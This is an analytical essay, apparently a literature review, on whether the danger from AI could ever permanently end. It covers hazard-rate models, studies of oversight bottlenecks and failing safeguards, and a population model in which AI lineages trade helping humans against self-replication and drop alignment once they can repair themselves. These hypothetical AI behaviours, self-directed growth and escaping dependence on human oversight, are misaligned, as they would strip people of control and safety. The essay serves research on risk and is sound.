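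Much of the harm from competition falls on all sides. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, and two civilisations racing to settle the galaxy might both waste resources they would rather have saved. Everyone therefore has a reason to agree to stop, and future technology may make such agreements easier to keep. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these problems. He worries more about a rival that wins because of what it values.

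The usual reassurance is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which the AI researcher Paul Christiano brought into debates about AI from the mathematics of games. Suppose one agent wants a universe full of happy people and another wants a universe full of paperclips. Both will first need energy, materials and protection from attack. The first agent can therefore copy everything the second does and spend its gains on people at the end. If copying always works, good values don't put an agent at a competitive disadvantage, and an agent that begins with half the resources should expect to end with roughly half.

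Copying a winning strategy fails when the strategy destroys what the copier hoped to gain by winning. Carlsmith's extreme example is an agent he calls a locust, which values growth and consumption for their own sake. A locust might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Even the paperclip-maker would refuse to do this, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. Other agents can't bargain with the locust to avoid this waste, because the locust doesn't mind it.

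Other failures are less exotic. An agent that refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying, and one that cares about suffering won't copy a strategy that causes a lot of it. Anyone protecting biological humans has a fragile population to defend. An agent that doesn't care what its descendants value can skip the work of preventing value drift, and agents that stop to reflect may fall behind those that don't.

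How much this matters depends partly on whether defence beats attack in space. If whoever reaches a region first can hold it with little effort, locusts will get only the regions they reach first. Carlsmith has met people who are confident about this, but he isn't. He also admits that he has made his task easy by imagining a rival with whichever possible values would cause the most trouble. In practice, the only rivals that matter are those that somebody creates or that develop on their own. But if groups that value growth a little more also grow a little faster, natural selection could gradually produce something close to a locust without anyone intending it.

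Carlsmith isn't sure that a world of locusts would be worthless. The locusts would have to be very intelligent and build spaceships, and perhaps any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious. He still thinks such a world could plausibly be bad enough that people shouldn't risk it.

The classic remedy is to restrict competition, for instance by forbidding anyone to create locusts or by limiting growth and military power. Voluntary agreements would not be enough, because somebody would need the power to stop those who refused, for as long as new locusts could appear. Carlsmith finds this frightening because whoever held that power might become a tyrant or halt all growth and learning. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restriction. If he is right, even a civilisation that had solved alignment would need permanent enforcement, unless defence were so easy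 that locusts did little harm.

### No decisive moment

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) approach the question very differently in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of the transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on the technology. Their view grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Narayanan and Kapoor objected to treating AI as something like a separate species. They counted even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

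In the newer essay, they accuse many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics of the same mistake. Both groups assume that superintelligence would remove every obstacle, so both treat the technology as the only thing that matters. The essay's main counterexample is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years, so somebody has to work out how to make testing faster without making it unsafe.

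If AI changes the world through hospitals, courts and companies, each at its own pace, there may be no single day on which humanity wins or loses. Kapoor and colleagues also expect very capable models to remain widely available. Aligning the models and keeping them from people who would misuse them would then be only part of the defence. They want society's resilience to become central to that defence, and call it the most neglected part today. Resilience is the ability to absorb damage and recover, and it needs constant upkeep. Hospitals, for example, have to keep practising how to run without their computers.

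All this suggests a permanent condition, but Kapoor and colleagues don't claim it is one. They write of a "transition" and a "turbulent period". Adaptation could take fifty years and then be largely finished, leaving AI about as worrying as mains electricity, which still kills people but doesn't threaten civilisation. Their argument is stronger against the idea that a single event will be decisive than against the idea that the danger eventually passes.

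People who expect a decisive event can reply that resilience helps only if someone survives to recover. They can also argue that obstacles slow some uses of AI much more than others. A new drug has to wait for regulatory approval, but a cyberattack or an engineered virus doesn't. Slow institutions might therefore delay the benefits of AI while doing little to delay the worst harms.

The disagreement depends partly on whether AI will soon take over its own development and improve within months. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously enough to test for it. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading AI agents had written. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. These results are useful evidence about the agents of 2026, but AI is improving so fast that they are weak evidence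 about agents in 2030. METR's assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic is also evidence for the other side.

### Staying alive for thousands of years

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask what would have to happen for humanity to survive AI for a few thousand years. They don't count AI control of government as a failure if people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives, so some of the people they count as survivors would be disempowered.

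They describe four ways to survive:

- Scientists never work out how to build extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans it.
- Extremely powerful systems exist, but have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity.
- Some systems do have such a goal, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25 per cent. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, it is about 66 per cent. But a success has to last for thousands of years to count, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that most would last that long.

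A scientific barrier would be the easiest to live with, because nobody would have to maintain it, but a real one is hard to find. Some people expect progress to stall because developers will run out of human data to train on, or because AI needs a fundamentally new design. Cappelen and colleagues observe that such problems matter more over decades than over millennia.

A ban would have to be an equilibrium, meaning an arrangement that people have no continuing reason to abandon. A ban on anything more powerful than current systems would have a fuzzy boundary. Cappelen and colleagues consider clearer bans, on all machine learning or even on programming languages, but these would be enormously costly. An AI disaster might persuade people to accept a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. However, their examples are all far too recent to show that a technology can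 be held back for a thousand years. They also point out that a safety technique that prevents a small disaster in 2030 might also prevent the ban that the disaster would have prompted, leaving people exposed to a much worse system in 2040.

Systems without destructive goals wouldn't end the danger either. If the first extremely powerful systems had no interest in people and left Earth, humanity would survive them, but the laboratories would have gained nothing from their work, so they would start building systems that people can use. Cappelen and colleagues call indifferent AI "not an equilibrium" because it gives developers no reason to stop.

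Cappelen and colleagues' most detailed argument is about oversight. Most safeguards have what they call a bottleneck, a point where they rely on something that can fail, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch. A small chance of failure may be tolerable for a year, but small risks add up over thousands of years unless they are almost perfectly correlated. The AI systems also become more powerful over that time, and old safeguards may not work on them. They conclude that oversight would have to be nearly perfect, and that fallible safeguards are unlikely to make it so.

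They then consider the hope that AI will make AI safer. Even if safety techniques improve faster than the danger on average, they expect the balance to fluctuate. From time to time a system will gain an ability that existing safeguards can't handle, and people will be exposed until new safeguards arrive. Over a long enough period, those intervals could add up to a high chance of destruction, even if life was very safe most of the time.

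People might also give up their safety voluntarily. Once developers have a system under good control, they will be tempted to give up a little of that control to make the system much more powerful. Cappelen and colleagues think this has already happened many times. Developers had useful systems with almost no chance of causing serious harm, and went on to build more powerful ones that they controlled less well.

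Humanity needs at least one working protection at any given time, but these arguments don't quite show that any single protection must last for thousands of years, because one could replace another. A ban might hold for sixty years, until researchers had developed much better oversight, and that oversight might hold until they understood how to give AI systems reliably safe goals. This is easier than making a ban last for millennia, although every handover would have to succeed.

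The argument from fluctuations also assumes that the dangerous intervals don't become much rarer, shorter or milder. If each carried half the risk of the one before, their combined risk would never exceed twice that of the first. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to expect such intervals, but no reason to think the risk they carry won't fall in this way.

It is also unclear whether new abilities will keep appearing. Cappelen and colleagues describe AI's capacity to improve as potentially unlimited, but technology may eventually reach a point where little is left to discover. Carlsmith mentions this idea in his talk and isn't sure it is right. If it is, AI systems would stop gaining abilities that surprise their overseers, and people could spend centuries improving their defences against a fixed list of dangers. They would still have to guard against everything on the list, including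 any way to end humanity with few resources.

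## Models of risk that accumulates over time

Cappelen and colleagues warn that small risks add up over thousands of years. But the total might stay low if the risks shrink fast enough, and simple mathematics shows how fast they would have to shrink.

Divide the future into centuries, and let rₜ be the hazard rate in century t, meaning the chance of catastrophe in that century provided none has happened before it. People survive three centuries only if they get through the first, then the second, then the third, so their chance is

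(1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × (1 − r₃).

Over T centuries, the product has T factors. The centuries don't have to be independent, because each century's hazard rate is already conditional on surviving the earlier ones.

Eventual catastrophe is not necessarily certain even if every century carries some danger, because the product can keep shrinking forever without approaching zero. If every hazard rate is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is above zero when r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … adds up to a finite number, and zero when it doesn't.

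The proof uses the fact that 1 − r is never more than e^(−r), so the chance of surviving T centuries is at most e^(−sum of the first T hazard rates). If the sum grows without limit, that chance falls to zero. If the sum is finite, the hazard rates must eventually stay below a half. For any such r, 1 − r is at least e^(−2r), so the chance of surviving every century from then on is at least e^(−2 × the remaining sum), which is above zero. The earlier centuries are finite in number and each leaves some chance of survival, so the chance of surviving all centuries is also above zero.

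Three cases show the difference:

| Hazard rate | Survival after 10 centuries | After 100 | After 1,000 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% in every century | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 10% in the first century, then half as much each century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% divided by the number of the century | 74% | 59% | 47% | 0 |

The first world looks the safest at the start because its hazard rate is a tenth of that in the other two, but the rate never falls. In the second world, the hazard rates add up to only 20 per cent, and almost all of that comes in the first five centuries.

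In the third world, the hazard rate falls to 5 per cent in the second century, 3.3 per cent in the third and one in ten thousand by the thousandth. These rates are proportional to the terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, so catastrophe is eventually certain even though the danger keeps falling towards zero. But it may take a very long time. After 138 million centuries, roughly the present age of the universe, the chance of survival would still be about 14 per cent, so a danger that is permanent in the mathematical sense can matter very little to anyone who will ever live.

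Superintelligent systems could exist forever without making catastrophe certain, but not if they pose a risk of catastrophe, however small, that stays the same every year.

### How low is low enough?

If people are willing to accept a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe over all the time that remains, they have reached existential security when 1 minus the product of all the remaining factors is below 1 per cent. For small risks, this means that the remaining hazard rates add up to less than about 0.01.

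This century's hazard rate isn't enough to establish whether a civilisation's total remaining risk is below 1 per cent, because the total also depends on how fast the rate falls. If the rate halves every century, the total is twice the current rate, so the current rate has to be below 0.5 per cent. If the rate takes ten centuries to halve, the total is about fifteen times the current rate, which then has to be below 0.07 per cent. A civilisation that starts with a hazard rate of 10 per cent has about a 22 per cent chance of surviving for ever if the rate halves every ten centuries, compared with 81 per cent if it halves every century.

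Surviving "for ever" is an idealisation, since asteroids and supervolcanoes will remain a threat whatever people do about AI. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that puts the risk to humanity from natural catastrophes below one in 870,000 a year. The paper's model omits this risk, so a civilisation that survives in the model is one that avoids destroying itself before a natural catastrophe destroys it.

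A fixed hazard also makes eventual catastrophe certain only if we are sure that the hazard is above zero. If there is an even chance that it is 1 per cent a century and an even chance that it is zero, the chance of surviving for ever is 50 per cent. Similarly, when we don't know whether a safety method is sound, each success makes it more likely that the method was sound all along, so the estimated hazard falls even if nobody improves the method.

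### Why the value of the future depends on the hazard

Thorstad's doubts about the time of perils come from a model of what the future is worth. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes the model from Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r, and that a catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The expected value of the future is then

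v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth four centuries if the risk is 20 per cent a century, and almost a thousand if the risk is 0.1 per cent.

If somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v/r, counting this century and everything expected after it. The expected gain is the product of the two, in which r cancels, leaving only fv.

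Halving this century's risk is worth half a century, whether the risk falls from 20 per cent to 10 per cent or from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A greater danger gives people more risk to remove, but it also means that the civilisation they save will probably not last long. Removing all of this century's risk is worth only one more century. A cut of one percentage point is worth less when the risk is higher, falling from half a century when the risk is 2 per cent to a twentieth of a century when it is 20 per cent.

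Thorstad tries several ways of making the gain larger. One is to assume that later centuries are worth more than this one. If the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third three times as much and so on, then cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent, is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of the century's number, the same cut is worth four and a half times as much as the present century. If every century has the same value, as originally assumed, cutting the risk in all of them by a tenth is worth five-ninths of a century. All these gains are far smaller than the enormous values people often give for preventing extinction.

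The change that works is a time of perils. Let the high risk r last for N centuries and then drop to a much lower level. Most of the gain from cutting this century's risk is then

f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × the value of the safe future.

The value of the safe future is large only if the later risk is very low. It also depends on the chance of surviving the rest of the perilous period, (1 − r)^(N−1), which shrinks quickly as N grows. If the perilous risk is 20 per cent per century, the period lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent, an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk is worth 160 centuries. If the risk falls only to 1 per cent, the action is worth 1.6 centuries. If the perilous period lasts fifty centuries, the action is worth about 0.1 centuries whatever comes afterwards, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving the period.

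Even the best of these worlds lacks existential security in the strict sense. A fixed risk of 0.01 per cent a century still makes catastrophe certain over unlimited time, though people could expect to last about a million years first. That may be long enough for people who want a valuable future, but a permanent one would require the risk to keep falling.

A small fixed risk is also much harder to achieve than it sounds. *Summary*, a forum digest of a later paper by Thorstad, considers what it would take for humanity to survive the billion years until Earth becomes less habitable. For even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need a constant risk below about two in a million per century. Many people who worry about existential risk put this century's risk at 15 to 20 per cent or more, so it would have to fall by a factor of about 100,000.

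### Will the perils end?

Thorstad thinks a drop of that kind is unlikely, and considers three reasons given for expecting one. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, which he thinks lacks detail. For example, a united humanity might take existential risk more seriously than separate countries do, but China and India each already have more than 15 per cent of the world's people. Uniting the world would multiply the number of people each of those governments cares about by less than seven, which is far too small an increase to support the argument.

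The second is settling other planets. This would help against asteroids, but the pessimists most fear engineered diseases and misaligned AI, and he doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop a superintelligence in control of Earth. The third, which he considers the best, is that a richer society will spend more on safety.

But Thorstad mentions the argument that matters most here only in a footnote, which is that AI might itself end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks. He sets it aside, saying that it depends on conceptual and empirical questions too difficult for the space of a paper. His model therefore shows that believers in the transition have to prove that the perilous period will be short and the later risk very low, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The later version, *High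 risk, low reward*, keeps the main conclusion that pessimism about existential risk greatly reduces the value of fighting it.

A report by David Bernard for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, takes up the missing argument. He splits the AI version of the time of perils into 18 premises, some about the present danger and others about morality or the size of the future. The premises most relevant to permanence are that aligned AI could solve the other existential risks, that it would stop misaligned AI from appearing later, that it would stay aligned indefinitely, that no bad actor would ever control an obedient system, and that no unknown danger would turn up.

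If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had an even chance of being true, the whole case would have about a 0.0004 per cent chance of being true. At 75 per cent each, the chance would be about 0.6 per cent. Bernard rightly warns against taking these numbers seriously. A system able to solve every other existential risk would probably also be able to stop a hostile rival, so the premises tend to be true or false together. Some may not be needed. Several, such as the premise that animals' lives will not be too bad, have nothing to do with whether the danger ends. The list is more useful for showing how the transition argument could fail than for calculating how likely it is to succeed.

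His colleague Arvo Muñoz Morán worked on the mathematics. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* and the technical report behind it, Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extend Thorstad's version of the model to more varied patterns of risk, safety measures whose effects last for different lengths of time, and new kinds of growth in value. According to *Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series, the results depend heavily on how long a reduction in risk lasts. Preventing extinction had astronomical value only if the value of a century grew with the cube of time, or along an S-shaped curve like the one that settling other planets might produce. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a forum discussion of the model, one participant agrees that risk is unlikely to stay the same for long eras and would like to see a time of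 perils modelled in which risk decays, which is the decisive case under the survival formula.

A different reply accepts most of what Thorstad says, but holds that people can have good reason to try for a low-risk arrangement even if they are unlikely to reach one. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that risk falls to 0.01 per cent a century after two perilous centuries, and that otherwise it stays at 20 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16 centuries. That is less than the 160 centuries it would be worth if the fall were certain, but far more than the tenth of a century it would be worth if the perils were certain to continue.

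This is a good reply to someone who thinks the effort is pointless, though it gets weaker as the chance shrinks. Bernard notes that at very small probabilities, people would be basing everything they do on an outcome they hardly believe in. Because the reply is about value, it gives people a reason to work for a permanent end to the danger but doesn't show that one is likely.

### Does it help to hurry?

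Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether faster technological progress makes long-run survival more likely. The answer depends on whether the danger is a state risk or a transition risk. They treat time as continuous, so the total hazard over all future time, X, is an integral. The chance of survival is e^(−X), which, as before, is above zero only if X is finite.

They begin with pure state risk, where the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. As technology advances, each level adds its hazard, multiplied by the time people spend at that level, to the total. Faster progress lowers the total because people spend less time at the levels it speeds them through. This holds even if a more dangerous level arrives sooner and makes the next decade riskier, because people were going to pass through that level anyway. If the total is infinite, catastrophe is certain whether or not progress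 temporarily speeds up.

A permanent change in the speed of technological growth can affect humanity's survival more than a temporary one. Suppose the hazard is inversely proportional to the level of technology. If technology grows by the same amount every year, the hazard falls like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and humanity is eventually doomed. If technology doubles at regular intervals, the hazard halves each time, and humanity has a chance of surviving. Stopping growth altogether is the worst choice, because the hazard then stays at its present level. Going backwards is little better. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924, when the hazard may have been much lower. People would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

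However, all this assumes that everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In the paper's counterexample, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that falls like 1/t², however fast technology grows. If technology grows a little more slowly than in proportion to time, the total hazard over time is finite. If it grows a little faster, the total is infinite and surviving indefinitely becomes impossible. This looks worryingly like AI, where capabilities might speed up while laws and safety research do not.

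The model so far gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add a government that can reduce the hazard by giving up some consumption. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more, so they become willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard rises at first and later falls. Economists call this a Kuznets curve, and some have proposed a similar pattern for pollution.

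For survival to be possible, though, the hazard has to fall fast enough, and that depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If doubling consumption more than halves the value of an extra dollar, the hazard eventually falls exponentially and survival is possible. If doubling consumption exactly halves that value, the hazard falls like 1/t and catastrophe is certain, as in the last row of the table. If doubling consumption reduces that value by less than half, the hazard settles at a fixed level above zero and catastrophe is again certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the first case fits the economic evidence best.

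In their example, the hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks around the middle of this century. The chance of survival from now on is about 65 per cent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the settings for clarity, so the example isn't a forecast.

Thorstad objected to the first version of Aschenbrenner's model, from 2020, partly because it treated consumption as the source of existential risk, whereas most pessimists blame technology. In the newer model, risk rises with technology unless policy holds it down, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this meets the objection. Thorstad also objected that the fall in risk depends on governments choosing safety well, when every country would rather leave the sacrifices to others. That objection still has force, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that a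 bad enough failure of policy could reverse their result.

Transition risk, by contrast, comes from developing new technology, so a world that stopped doing so would face no hazard. The effect of going faster depends on whether experiments become more dangerous when people do many of them at once. If each carries the same risk at any pace, as in the economist Charles Jones's comparison with Russian roulette, going faster brings the risk forward without changing the total. Going faster raises the total risk if doing many experiments at once makes them more dangerous, and lowers it if that makes them less dangerous. A good policy response can strengthen the case for speed, because one safety measure, such as testing sewage for new diseases, may protect against several experiments at the same time.

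Real technology probably carries both kinds of risk. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of progress with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted in the business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest rate may be finite if crowding makes experiments more dangerous, but any state risk keeps it above zero. The newsletter itself goes much further and concludes that pausing merely increases exposure. That would follow only if people learned nothing during the pause and the next step carried no special danger.

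### State and transition risk in a model of AI

The economist Li Gan has applied the same distinction to the arrival of very powerful AI. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an 18-month takeoff that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. The hazard at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge).

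State hazard is the danger per month of having systems of a given ability in the world. Step hazard is the danger of each gain in ability. Slowing development adds months of exposure to the state hazard but does not itself change the total step hazard. It also gives developers more time to learn, and what they learn reduces both hazards.

This is why a pause in Gan's model differs from stagnation in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan explains that during a pause the step hazard stops, while the state hazard continues but falls as knowledge grows. Gan assumes that a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36, a figure chosen to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about how much extra time would help. Gan acknowledges in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much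 safety research reduces the hazard.

Gan takes the figure of a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the same group, and treats it as the top of a range that begins at 25 per cent. The baseline assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff does, perhaps because the final system, if people still control it, can help to align its successors. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* makes much the same assumption, that total risk will stop rising after superintelligence arrives because either a catastrophe has already happened or the system can prevent one. In the survival formula, this assumption sets every later hazard rate to zero.

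Gan also tries the model without the assumption that the danger stops after the takeoff. If a quarter of the final state hazard remains, the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 95.6 per cent. If all of it remains, the chance is 99.98 per cent. Safety research continues and, at the assumed rate, halves the remaining hazard about every eight months. The hazards therefore add up to a finite total, but it is large because they start so high. These results describe a deliberately grim scenario and don't estimate the real danger, but they show how much assuming that the danger stops can lower the risk calculated in such a model.

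### Nuclear weapons as a state risk already running

Nuclear war is a man-made state risk that people have lived with long enough to ask what we can learn from experience. The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since.

Eighty-one years without a nuclear war don't rule out a substantial annual risk. If the chance of war had been 3.6 per cent every year, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of getting through all 81 years without one. So, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, the highest annual rate consistent with the record is about 3.6 per cent. Counting from 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a war between two nuclear powers became possible, raises that limit to about 3.8 per cent. At 3.6 per cent a year, the chance of another century without nuclear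 war is about 2.5 per cent.

The true rate may be much lower. *Book Review*, a forum post about Aschenbrenner's model, uses 0.2 per cent a year as an illustration, and points out that even at this rate nuclear war is eventually certain if safety never improves. But the record is weak evidence for choosing between 0.2 per cent and 1 per cent, since 81 years without nuclear war would happen about 85 per cent of the time at the lower rate and 44 per cent of the time at the higher one. Over a thousand years, the chance of avoiding nuclear war is about 14 per cent at the lower rate and only 0.004 per cent at the higher one.

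These calculations assume a constant rate, but the real rate presumably rises in a crisis and falls when relations improve. They also concern nuclear war rather than extinction, and a nuclear war might well leave many survivors.

A run of quiet years is also much weaker evidence about catastrophes that would leave no survivors than about ordinary accidents, because every surviving civilisation has a clean record. If a thousand worlds each had a 5 per cent chance of complete destruction every year, about sixteen would be left after 81 years. Historians in all sixteen would see a perfect record and might easily conclude that their world was safe. Near misses are better evidence because people survive to count them.

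A long peace with superintelligence would be just as hard to interpret. Even without survivorship bias, people would need about 30,000 uneventful years to rule out an annual hazard of 0.01 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A constant hazard of that size would bring a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within 10,000 years. To know that the danger was over, people would have to understand why the hazard was falling.

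## Models of humans and AI as two populations that affect each other

The hazard could keep falling if AI systems that are useful to people spread faster than those that aren't. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler made a similar guess, that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao (2026) modeled this idea mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* and found that dependence alone isn't enough. People also have to direct their help to the systems that have been useful, and both the dependence and this selectivity can fade.

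The basic unit of the population model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. Instances that share a policy, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes between three months and a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. Lineages that finance more new instances become more common, whether or not any system has the goal of reproducing.

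In each cycle, an instance either spends all its earnings on making more copies or gives up part of them to do something useful for people, such as public-health work. Lo and Zhao call the useful behaviour aligned and the alternative self-directed. The terms refer only to behaviour, so an instance with terrible aims counts as aligned for as long as it helps.

Doing good for humanity as a whole doesn't help an AI lineage compete with other lineages. If better public health makes people richer and they buy more computers, every lineage benefits, including those that did nothing to help. A lineage that uses its resources to help needs to get something in return that its rivals don't.

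### Helping people as insurance

In the model, people help AIs recover after a disaster. Copies of an AI system share data centres, power supplies and weights (the numbers that training produces), so one fault can disable them all. People then choose which instances to restore. If they prefer those that have been useful, an AI that helps people gives up a little in normal times but is more likely to be restored after a failure.

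Suppose a shared failure happens in one cycle out of 50 and helping people uses up 10 per cent of an instance's resources. After a failure, people restore every instance that helped and no others, and AI can't repair itself. Three lineages start at the same size and go through 49 quiet cycles and then a failure. No instances help in the first lineage, all of them help in the second, and a fifth help in the third.

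Just before the failure, the selfish lineage is the largest. The mixed lineage is 37 per cent as large as the selfish one, and the fully helpful lineage is only 0.6 per cent as large, because it has given up a tenth of its growth 49 times. The failure wipes out the selfish lineage and four-fifths of the mixed one, but the mixed lineage is still about 13 times as large as the fully helpful one.

A fifth is also the best possible share in this example. Let f be the share of instances that help, p the chance of a failure in each cycle and c the cost of helping. A quiet cycle multiplies the lineage by m(1 − cf), where m is the growth of a selfish lineage. A failure multiplies it by f × h_H, where h_H measures how much human help restores. The lineage with the fastest long-run growth is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth,

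(1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)] + p log(f × h_H).

This is greatest when p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. With p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, f is 0.20.

In practice, people would make mistakes and AI might recover partly on its own. If people offer no reward except help after failures, the full formula is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1).

The symbols mean:

- f* is the share of aligned instances that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, f* is 0 or 1.
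- p is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle.
- c is the fraction of an instance's resources that helping people costs.
- s is targeting accuracy, the chance that people restore an instance that helped. They restore an instance that didn't help with chance 1 − s.
- h_H is human restoration capacity, the number of instances that human help adds to the next cycle for each instance people choose to restore.
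- h_A is self-repair capacity, the number that each instance contributes to the next cycle after a failure without human help.

The formula applies when s is above a half. At a half, people choose at random, so helping them earns nothing and f* is 0. The two subtractions account for help that goes to instances that didn't earn it and for the lineage's ability to manage without help.

Some alignment may not be enough for people to survive. For p = 0.02 and c = 0.10, the table shows the limits for any alignment at all and for human survival, if that requires an aligned share of 0.10.

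| | Targeting accuracy (s), if AI has no self-repair | Self-repair ratio (h_A/h_H), if targeting is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Any alignment | above about 0.855 | below about 0.204 |
| A share above 0.10 | above about 0.915 | below about 0.102 |

For values between the two rows, AI continues to do some good while the human population shrinks. Each limit also applies only if nothing else is wrong. An accuracy of 0.95 is high enough alone, and a self-repair ratio of 0.05 is low enough alone, but together they reduce f* to about 0.091, which is below 0.10.

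People could do better by paying for help in ordinary cycles too. If the reward is a fraction B of what an instance normally earns, full alignment is the best strategy whenever (2s − 1)B is at least c. With a targeting accuracy (s) of 0.9 and a cost (c) of 10 per cent, a reward of 12.5 per cent is enough. Such payments don't rely on disasters, and they work even if AI can repair itself, as long as it still has a use for what people pay. They are also closer to how AI companies grow today. But customers pay for what is useful to them, which may not be good for everyone else.

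### How the arrangement wears away

A lineage can insure itself against failure with its own backup systems. With perfect targeting, an instance that devotes 10 per cent of its resources to helping people receives one full unit of human help after a failure. Once backups would restore more than this for the same resources, the lineage's best strategy switches abruptly to not helping people at all.

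Growth in the number of AI instances can have the same effect even if the technology doesn't improve. Suppose people can provide only a fixed total amount of help after each failure, and that an instance's self-repair capacity starts at 2 per cent of its share of that help. If the number of instances grows tenfold, each one's share falls to a tenth of what it was, and the self-repair ratio rises from 0.02 to 0.2. A little more growth takes the ratio past 0.204, and f* falls to zero. If AI can keep growing without any human help, alignment eventually disappears for good. If it can't, failures keep reducing its numbers, and in Lo and Zhao's simulation alignment came back each time.

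This argument is more convincing for hardware than for software. People can repair only so many damaged data centres at once, but a patch can fix a million copies as easily as one.

Humans can also undermine the arrangement by free riding. Finding out which systems were useful takes time and money, so if everyone benefits equally from the resulting good behaviour, people who skip the work do better than people who do it. Lo and Zhao treat careful and careless people as two hereditary types, and in this case the careful type dies out. Careful people can last if they get enough of the benefit for themselves, but only if there are enough of them. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10, no self-repair and everyone else choosing at random, more than 71 per cent of people must target perfectly before any alignment is worthwhile. An aligned share above 0.10 requires more than 83 per cent.

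Heredity is an odd way to model testing policies, because companies and governments can change them much faster than people have children. But companies and governments have the same temptation to leave expensive testing to others. They also have remedies that the model leaves out, such as using taxes to pay for testing that benefits everyone, as governments do with food inspection.

Lo and Zhao apply similar reasoning to people's ability to manage without AI. Keeping that ability puts people at a disadvantage in normal times and helps them only when AI fails. The share of people who keep it therefore settles at the chance of an AI failure in each human generation divided by the size of that disadvantage. In one example, the disadvantage is 30 per cent, and at least 40 per cent of people must stay independent for humans to penalise selfish AI strongly enough. The chance of an AI failure must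 then be at least 12 per cent in each human generation. If AI becomes more reliable than that, too few people stay independent to control it.

Alignment that people impose by restricting which systems may spread can also fade once the restrictions end.

### When AI cannot recover without people

The outcome is different if AI cannot repair itself. A shrinking human population can then restore fewer systems, so each failure reduces AI numbers more. As AI becomes scarcer, it does people less harm. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot fall to zero in these conditions. In one simulation, the aligned share stayed at 0.20, below the 0.32 that people needed. The human population declined, AI collapsed, people recovered, and then AI began to grow again.

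That is a grim kind of safety. The mathematics also allows a population to recover however small it becomes, whereas a few hundred scattered survivors might not. And for as long as AI existed, somebody would have to stop it from learning to repair itself.

Lo and Zhao also simulated AI that can repair itself, with human help increasing as the human population grows. They ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in their random failures. In one run, five failures during the first human generation slowed AI's growth, giving the human population time to grow and offer more help. By generation 4 the aligned share had passed the required 0.32, and the human population grew without limit from then on.

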